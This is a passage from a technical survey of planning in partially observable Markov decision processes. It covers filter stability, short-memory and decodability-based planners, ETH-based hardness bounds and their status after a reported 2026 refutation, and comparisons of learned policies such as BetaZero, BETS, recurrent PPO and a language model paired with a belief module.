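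Any two of the four states overlap in at most half of their observations. But an agent that doesn't know how the coin landed sees each number a quarter of the time whether the fact is X or Y, so it never learns which is true. Golowich and colleagues use this idea to hide the clauses of a 3SAT formula in a POMDP whose size is polynomial in that of the formula. The best policy is worth 1 if some assignment satisfies all m clauses, and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise. Planning to within an error smaller than 1/m is therefore NP-hard under the pairwise condition.

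### How a filter forgets its starting point

Suppose two agents start with different beliefs and then see the same actions and observations. Their filters are stable if their beliefs converge. In Tiger, for example, suppose the tiger is on the left. One agent knows this, the other starts by giving it a probability of 0.5, and both then hear the same growls. The table shows the distance between their beliefs, averaged over the growls they might hear.

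| Growls heard | Average distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.014 |
| 26 | 0.00004 |

The beliefs converge only on average. If the first growl misleadingly comes from the right, the second agent's probability that the tiger is on the left falls to 0.15, and the distance between the two beliefs rises from 1 to 1.7.

Boyen and Koller's error bound relies on random transitions, so it does not cover a tiger that stays put. Here the observations correct the error instead. Golowich and colleagues prove that, if one agent starts from the correct belief and the other from a uniform one, the average distance after t steps is at most

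4|S| (1 − ω⁴/2⁴⁰)ᵗ,

whatever the transitions and the policy.

A natural way to prove such a result is to track the relative entropy between the two beliefs. On average, an observation reduces it by at least ω²/2 times the squared distance between the beliefs. This reduction can become very small as the beliefs approach each other, so the argument shows only that the error falls roughly as 1/t. Planning needs much faster convergence because small errors add up over the horizon.

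Golowich and colleagues get a much better rate by tracking the square root of the relative entropy. They show that either the beliefs are far enough apart for the average relative entropy to fall quickly, or the relative entropy varies widely from one observation to another. This variation lowers the average of the square root. For example, if the relative entropy is 1 and becomes 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average stays at 1, but the average of its square root falls to about 0.71. The resulting rate is not quite exponential, because the number of steps needed to bring the error down to ε grows with the square of log(1/ε). The exponential bound above comes from a longer argument of the same kind that uses the Rényi divergence instead of relative entropy.

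### Planning with a short memory

If the filter forgets its starting point, the agent can choose its actions by looking only at the last L steps. The planner works as follows:

1. For each possible sequence of L actions and observations, it starts from a uniform belief and applies the usual updates. This gives an approximate belief for that sequence.
2. It works backwards from the last step of the task, computing the best action and its value for every sequence. Adding a new action and observation to a sequence removes the oldest ones.
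3. While acting, the agent looks up its last L steps in the resulting table. In the first L steps it uses its exact belief.

If the approximate belief is on average within ε/(2H²) of the exact one at every step, the policy loses at most ε over a horizon of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Combining this with the rate of forgetting gives a running time of

H(|A||Z|)^(C log(|S|H/ε)/ω⁴)

for some constant C.

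This guarantee can hold even when the covering number is large. Golowich and colleagues describe a POMDP in which the sensor shows the agent's position half the time and is blank otherwise, and the agent can move probability from any position to any other. During a long run of blanks, the agent can produce so many different beliefs that covering them all takes exponentially many points. But long runs of blanks are rare, so the short-memory planner can handle them badly without losing much on average.

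### Quasipolynomial time in practice

For fixed ω, the running time is quasipolynomial, with an exponent that grows only logarithmically. The table compares typical growth rates for a problem of size n.

| n | n³ | n^(log₂ n) | 2ⁿ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2,100 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ | 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 10⁵³ | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

Quasipolynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth, but it can still be too fast to be useful. A bigger problem here is the size of the constants. For Tiger with 100 steps and a total error of 1, the bound on forgetting requires a memory of about 55 trillion steps. Any memory longer than the horizon includes the whole history, so the planner would search exhaustively. Even with ω = 1, when the latest observation reveals the state, the bound requires about 13 trillion steps.

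Much of this comes from the proof rather than the problem. In the Tiger example, the average distance falls below the required 1/20,000 after 26 growls. But a table covering every sequence of 26 steps would still have about 2 × 10²⁰ entries for each step of the task, so a sharper proof alone would not make this method practical with its present guarantee.

Weak sensors also slow forgetting. With 85% reliable growls, reducing the distance 100-fold takes roughly 14 growls, but with 55% reliable ones (ω = 0.1) it takes about 900. Golowich and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which the required memory grows as 1/ω² instead of 1/ω⁴ but gains an extra logarithmic factor. They also prove that no general bound on forgetting can improve on the 1/ω² dependence.

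### Decodability

Observability can hold only if there are at least as many observations as states. Dobson and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition. A POMDP is decodable with constant ρ if there is a rule for guessing the current state from the latest observation that is correct with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The rule may be random. If D(s | z) is the probability of guessing s after observing z, the condition is

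Σ_z O(s, z) D(s | z) ≥ ρ for every state s,

where O(s, z) is the probability of observing z in state s. In Tiger, guessing the side of the growl gives ρ = 0.85. If at most m states can produce any given observation, choosing one of them at random gives ρ = 1/m.

Dobson and colleagues prove that every POMDP with observability constant ω is decodable with ρ at least ω²/9. But a decodable POMDP can have an ω of 0. Suppose a robot always sees its position. At the start it reads a blurred sign showing which of two rooms contains its charger, and it has to remember what it read. It can read off its position and guess the room by tossing a coin, so ρ is 1/2. Away from the sign, the robot's observations are the same whichever room contains the charger, so ω is 0.

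The constant ρ is also easy to compute. The planner chooses the probabilities D(s | z) that make the smallest success rate as large as possible. The success rates depend linearly on these probabilities, so this is a linear program with about |S||Z| variables. But Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best ω is NP-hard in general, by encoding the problem of dividing a network into two large parts with few links between them.

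### Planning without forgetting

The robot with the charger cannot plan with a short memory, because it would soon forget the sign. Dobson and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking when a guess was last correct.

After each observation, the agent guesses the state. The planner treats some of the correct guesses as "reveals", chosen so that a reveal occurs with probability ρ/2 at every step, independently of the state. The agent never learns which guesses were reveals. But if the last reveal was, say, three steps ago, the agent's guess at that step was correct, and the agent can compute its present belief from that guess and the actions and observations since. Its full belief is a weighted average of these beliefs over the possible times of the last reveal.

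The planner therefore stores the last L steps, including the guesses, and one weight for each possible time. In the charger example, the robot's probability that the charger is in the left room is the total weight of the times at which it guessed "left". The weights still reflect the evidence from the sign long after the sign has dropped out of the stored steps. The planner can update the weights using only what it has stored, so the filter doesn't have to forget anything.

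The chance of having no reveal in L steps is (1 − ρ/2)^L. Dobson and colleagues set

L = (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε),

and round the weights to a grid, which is manageable because there are only about L of them. The running time is then quasipolynomial for fixed ρ.

They also construct a POMDP with constant ρ in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to |S|. Half of its observations narrow the state down to two possibilities, one in each of two groups. The state never changes group, and the other observations give only a faint clue to which group it is in. A planner that relied on forgetting would have to remember far too many steps to run in quasipolynomial time.

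The formula for L has no enormous constant, and it gives 25 for Tiger with 100 steps and ε = 1. But the planner has to prepare for every combination of 25 actions, observations, guesses and rounded weights, and the bound on the number of combinations is above 10¹⁷⁰. A full belief tree 100 steps deep has only about 10⁷⁸ leaves. The method takes less computation than the full tree at longer horizons, but by then both are far from feasible.

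The condition also doesn't describe most of the benchmark problems. The success rates over all states sum to at least ρ|S|, but the sum cannot exceed |Z|, because the guessing probabilities for each observation add up to 1. So ρ is at most |Z|/|S|. For Tag that is 30/870, or about 3%, and for RockSample with 8 rocks it is 2/12,545, or about 0.02%. Several planners do well on both problems, so something other than this condition must explain their performance.

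### The lower bound and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasipolynomial time is the best possible for observable POMDPs. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Under this assumption, if K is the largest of |S|, |A|, |Z| and H, no planner can guarantee a small constant error in time K^(o(log K/ω)), where the exponent grows more slowly than log K/ω.

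The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a POMDP that plays many rounds. In each round:

1. The process secretly picks a clause at random.
2. The agent sets the variables in blocks of √(ωn), which takes √(n/ω) steps.
3. At each step, a sensor shows the full state, including the clause, with probability ω. Otherwise it shows a random state.
4. The agent fails the round if its values leave the clause false.

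The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has never failed, and 0 otherwise. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can repeat it in every round to guarantee a reward of 1. If none does, the agent may still get through a round by seeing the clause in time and setting the remaining variables to satisfy it. But occasionally the sensor shows only random states for a whole round, and then the agent fails with probability at least 1/m. Over about n³e^(2√(ωn)) rounds, its chance of never failing is at most 1/2. A planner accurate to within 0.1 can therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

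The POMDP is large, with K of order n⁷e^(2√(ωn)). For fixed ω, log K grows like √n, so K^(log K) is 2^(O(n)), about as slow as trying every assignment. A planner whose exponent grew more slowly than log K would solve 3SAT in 2^(o(n)) time, contradicting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted ETH. The new algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), apart from a polynomial factor, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by one of its Claude models. Both proofs are formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The discovery has no immediate effect on practical computing. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates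 that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Because ETH is false, the 2022 proof no longer establishes the lower bound for planning. Dobson and colleagues restated the bound in November 2026 and extended it to decodable POMDPs, but they still assumed ETH. The statement "if ETH holds, planning takes quasipolynomial time" remains true, but it no longer gives any information about how long planning takes. The bound may still be true, a point Computational Complexity makes about ETH's consequences in general.

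The reduction does not depend on ETH, and it still provides some evidence that planning is hard. A planner that ran in time polynomial in K would solve 3SAT in 2^(O(√n)) time, far faster than the new algorithm. Many planners slower than polynomial would also solve 3SAT faster than the new algorithm does. The table gives the exponent of 2 for a million variables, using natural logarithms and setting the unknown constants to 1.

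| Way of solving 3SAT | Running time | Exponent for n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying every assignment | 2ⁿ | 1,000,000 |
| The October 2026 algorithm | 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) | about 706,000 |
| A planner that takes K^(√log K) steps | 2^(O(n^(3/4))) | about 31,600 |
| A planner that takes polynomial time | 2^(O(√n)) | 1,000 |

A weaker assumption, that 3SAT has no algorithm running in 2^(O(√n)) time, would therefore be enough to rule out polynomial-time planning for observable POMDPs. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and ETH had seemed plausible too. NP-hardness is also unlikely to replace ETH here, because if planning with fixed ω and a fixed error were NP-hard, the quasipolynomial planner would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time. That would be a far greater advance than the one in October.

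The refutation of ETH does not affect the PSPACE-hardness of planning in general, and it leaves open whether P equals NP. Planning also remains NP-hard when only pairs of states are distinguishable, because the reduction that proves this produces a POMDP of polynomial size. Golowich and colleagues also used this reduction with ETH to rule out some subexponential running times, but that stronger conclusion is no longer proven.

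## Learning to act without searching the belief space

An online planner searches almost from scratch before every action, even if it has encountered thousands of similar beliefs. A neural network can store what was learned from earlier experience. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples. A planner can use a network to guide its search, or an agent can act on the network's output without searching.

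### A network inside the search

Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *BetaZero*, adapt the method of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Their network takes a belief as input and returns an estimate of its value and a probability for each action. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The planner plays many simulated episodes, using tree search guided by the current network. At each step it records the belief, how strongly the search favoured each action, and the discounted reward earned over the rest of the episode.
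2. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the recorded rewards and proposes the actions that the searches favoured.

A better network improves the next round of searches, which then provide better examples.

POMCP estimates the value of a new node by simulating random actions from there. BetaZero uses the network's estimate instead, so the search can stop after a few steps. BetaZero also limits how many actions it tries at each belief, and samples them from the network's action probabilities. When Moss and colleagues sampled them uniformly instead, training failed on Light Dark, where the agent has only three actions.

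The search represents each belief by a set of particles, but the network receives only the mean and standard deviation of each state variable. In Light Dark, these numbers contain most of the information the agent needs. The agent should stop if the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is small, but go to the light first if the standard deviation is large. The network could not learn the task from the mean alone.

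The table compares BetaZero with planners that use no learning. The score for mineral exploration reflects the profit from deciding where to drill and whether to open a mine.

| Task | BetaZero | Its network without search | AdaOPS | POMCPOW | DESPOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light Dark, light at 5 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 3.78 | 3.21 | 2.37 |
| Light Dark, light at 10 | 16.77 | 13.74 | 5.22 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
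| RockSample[15, 15] | 20.15 | 10.96 | 20.67 | 11.14 | 18.44 |
| RockSample[20, 20] | 13.09 | 2.03 | 11.66 | 10.22 | 0.00 |
| Mineral exploration | 10.67 | 8.67 | 3.33 | 9.43 | 5.29 |

BetaZero's lead over the best unaided planner far exceeds sampling error only when the light is at 10. That task requires a long detour to gather information, and the unaided planners rarely search deep enough to find the detour's benefit. On RockSample, more computing time did not close the gap, as POMCPOW's performance levelled off even with 10 million search iterations.

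Much of the computation has moved into training, which took between 38 minutes and six hours per problem. The planner still has to update beliefs inside the search tree, and on RockSample[20, 20] the network was nearly useless without search.

### What the network can see

Two different beliefs can have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose each of two cells may contain an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied; under the other, either both are occupied or neither is. Each cell is occupied with probability 0.5 under both beliefs, so the means and standard deviations match and BetaZero's network receives identical inputs. An action that earns a reward only when both cells are occupied is worthless under the first belief but may be valuable under the second.

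*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate BETS, a planner that learns its own summary of the belief. One network turns a weighted set of particles into a list of numbers, and another generates new particles from that list. To update a belief, BETS generates particles, moves and weights them as a particle filter would, and summarises the result. Because it draws a fresh set each time, it doesn't keep copying the same few particles.

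They tested it against BetaZero and the unaided planners, giving each the same number of simulations and particles. All scores below are discounted.

| Task | BETS | Its network without search | BetaZero | Best unaided planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RockSample[15, 15] | 20.78 | 20.65 | 19.79 | 21.45 |
| RockSample[20, 20] | 14.97 | 13.91 | 11.30 | 10.77 |
| Light Dark, light at 5 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.08 |
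| Light Dark, light at 10 | 13.01 | 13.88 | 14.43 | 3.18 |
| PocMan, medium maze | 78.08 | 72.42 | 40.87 | 54.20 |
| PocMan, large maze | 78.95 | 77.47 | 69.87 | 60.49 |

On three of the six tasks, the BETS network without search beat every other planner with search. In PocMan, averaging can misrepresent the belief, because a ghost may be in any of several corridors and its average position may be somewhere it cannot be. Solinas and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks to predict returns from the mean and variance of a filter with 16 times as many particles, but the predictions were still less accurate than those from the learned summary. On RockSample[20, 20], the rocks are independent, so their means describe the belief completely. Solinas and colleagues attribute BetaZero's lower score on this task to its particles, which cover few of the million combinations of good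 and bad rocks.

The comparison somewhat favours BETS, because Solinas and colleagues tuned its settings on every task but BetaZero's only on PocMan. BETS needs a simulator that reveals the hidden state during training, and it must be retrained for each problem.

A network can also replace an α-vector. One vector for RockSample[20, 20] has 419 million entries and takes about 3.4 gigabytes. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network of under 20 megabytes to return the entry for any state. The planner still performs point-based backups, and each backup that finds a new plan trains another network on sampled states. It earned 12.31 on RockSample[20, 20], which was too large for SARSOP. On the version with 8 rocks, it earned 18.95 and SARSOP earned 21.57. Fitted networks can overestimate a plan's value, so the computed value is no longer a guaranteed lower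 bound.

### From histories straight to actions

A recurrent neural network can choose actions without computing a belief. Its memory is a list of numbers, which it updates at each step using the last action and the latest observation. It then uses the updated memory to choose the next action. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, instead processes a window of past actions and observations together.

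The memory takes the place of the belief, so it must differ between any two histories that require different actions, now or later. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes recurrent networks as approximating a sufficient statistic of the history. The memory can omit anything that never affects a decision. In Tiger, it needs only the current difference between the number of growls heard from the left and from the right. In T-Maze, a standard memory test, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor, so the agent has to remember one bit. In Battleship, it has to remember where it fired and what it hit.

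Designers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. A common method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which simulates many episodes and gradually makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected. Earlier studies had found that recurrent networks performed worse than methods designed for particular kinds of POMDP. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, showed that network design and training settings explained much of the gap. Their recurrent agent beat the specialised methods on 18 of 21 tasks.

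A recurrent agent can outperform a memoryless one for reasons other than memory. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that on several simulated walking tasks, a recurrent agent with part of the state hidden beat a memoryless agent that saw all of it. They therefore chose tasks where extra information about the state clearly helps. On these tasks, two recurrent methods and a transformer did better than an agent that saw only the current observation, but worse than one with more information. In Battleship, none of the three matched the upper reference, a policy that used explicit beliefs. Tao and colleagues left out one maze because none of the methods could learn it.

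### Recurrent networks against a belief-based solver

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent PPO with SAYNT, a solver that explores beliefs and also searches for small controllers. Each method had about 30 minutes per problem. Higher values are better, and the last three rows give the probability of reaching a goal.

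| Problem | States | Observations | SAYNT | Recurrent network | Extracted controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
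| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The network outperformed SAYNT on all the larger problems, where SAYNT had too many beliefs to explore and could hardly improve on a policy without memory. On rocks-16, SAYNT benefited from using the exact model and clearly outperformed the network.

A network's memory can take infinitely many values, so its performance can only be estimated by simulation. Hudák and colleagues therefore train a finite-state controller to imitate the network, because the controller can be evaluated exactly. The controller has a few memory nodes, and the current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node. Three nodes were enough to come close to the network's performance on these problems. Combining a three-node controller with a POMDP of 520,000 states gives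 a process with at most 1.56 million states, which standard software can evaluate. This evaluation does not show how much better another policy might be.

### A language model with a belief module

A language model can choose actions after reading a text log of everything that has happened. But two logs that imply the same belief may lead it to different actions, because their wording or order differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, place a Bayes filter between the environment and the model. Each step works as follows:

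1. The filter computes the exact belief from the known transition and observation probabilities.
2. A program lists the states and their probabilities in a prompt, together with a fixed description of the task.
3. The language model, which does not see the earlier actions and observations, replies with an action.

They prove that the combined agent follows a policy on the belief MDP, so equal beliefs give equal action probabilities. The policy is not necessarily optimal, because the standard prompt asks for the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which is a one-step lookahead. That works in Tiger, but a robot using it would never take a detour to read a sign.

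The abstract describes tests against six other methods and ten variants of the design, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the methods and three of the variants, to save money on calls to the language model. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 40 games of Tiger. Each game began with a growl that the agent heard without the usual penalty for listening, and ended when the agent opened a door.

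| What the language model received | Games won | Average discounted return | Listens per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact belief | 38 of 40 | 3.06 | 1.45 |
| The latest observation only | 32 of 40 | −12.00 | 0 |
| Its own description of its belief | 32 of 40 | −12.00 | 0 |

Without the module, the model opened a door immediately in every game. When Chattopadhayay and Halder kept the module but stopped it from using observations, the belief stayed at 0.5. The agent won one of 25 games, and in 23 others it was still listening when time ran out.

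The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate run of 25 games with the same settings, the full system won only 21 (84%). In a second task, where the agent attacks a simulated network with 64 possible states, the full system's average return was −2.80, compared with 7.87 for the model that described its belief in words and −5.40 for the one with only the latest observation. These differences are within sampling error.

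The tests also included no conventional planner, so they don't show whether a language model adds anything once the belief is available. In Tiger, a rule that opens a door when one side leads by two growls would win 97% of games with an average of about 1.7 listens. The module doesn't reduce the computation that exact filtering requires. The language model replaces the search for a plan, but there is no bound on how much reward its choices lose.

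### Why a fast network does not contradict the hardness results

A trained network can choose an action in milliseconds without contradicting the hardness theorems, which concern algorithms that take any POMDP as input and guarantee a good plan. A network is trained on many simulated episodes to act in one POMDP or a family of similar ones, and training doesn't guarantee that its policy is close to optimal.

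A network that acted perfectly in a POMDP encoding a logical formula would contain a winning strategy for that formula, and a different formula would require new training. For some formulas the network would almost certainly have to be enormous, because optimal policies in general are not expected to have short descriptions. The success of three-node controllers suggests that many benchmark problems have good policies that are much simpler.

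### Information that training never learns to use

Trial and error works badly when information is useful only in combination with a later action. In RockSample, sampling an unchecked rock gains or loses 10 points with equal probability, so it gains nothing on average and delays the reward for leaving. Checking a rock is also useless until the agent has learned to respond to the reading. An agent that has learned neither to check rocks nor to respond to the readings does best by walking straight to the exit.

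You et al. found that recurrent PPO usually settled on this policy, even with an extensive search for better settings and no time limit. It earned 6.30 on RockSample[11, 11] and 3.97 on RockSample[20, 20], which equal the exit reward of 10 discounted by 9 and 18 steps. SARSOP earned 19.09 on the smaller problem. The failure is not inevitable, since Tao et al. obtained better results with recurrent PPO on RockSample. You et al. suggest that differences in settings or in the problem may explain the different results.

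Longer detours are harder to discover. If an agent with four possible moves must follow a specific 15-step route to reach a sign, random moves succeed about once in a billion attempts. Even then, the agent gains nothing unless it then chooses the right room. A planner with a model can calculate the sign's value without having visited it, if it searches far enough ahead.

### When the model changes

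Suppose a network has learned to play Tiger with a sensor that is 85% reliable, and the sensor is replaced by one that is only 65% reliable. If the network still opens a door after hearing two more growls from one side than the other, it is correct 78% of the time and loses about 15 points per door on average. A planner with the old model would make the same mistake, but its designer could correct one number and plan again. The network needs more training, unless its original training included such sensors and taught it to recognise them.

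Hudák and colleagues trained networks for whole families of POMDPs that share the same actions and observations. After each round, they found the POMDP in which the extracted controller performed worst and added it to the training set. In a drone problem with 3,200 variants, adding variants at random instead made training unstable and the controller's worst-case performance much lower. On the family with the most states, up to 262,000 per POMDP, their method reached a worst-case value of −87, compared with −2,114 for the previous method, which computes its improvements from the full model. The previous method did better on the two families with the fewest states, 86 and 380.

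### Choosing between learning and planning

A learned policy is most attractive when the agent has to act very quickly, or when it will face the same problem often enough to justify the training. PPO also needs only a simulator, while a Bayes filter requires formulas for observation probabilities. If the network is good enough, adding search may help little. On RockSample[15, 15], the BETS network alone came within 1% of the return it earned with search, although it had learned from searches.

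Explicit planning is still preferable when a solver such as SARSOP can handle the problem, when useful information is far away, or when the model changes often. It also provides a standard for judging learned policies. Bhustali and colleagues found that the best learning method did 6.3% worse than SARSOP on the maintenance problem where only one of four components had to work. Other researchers have trained agents for systems of up to 100 components but could compare them only with rules of thumb, so it is unknown how far those agents fall short of the best policy.
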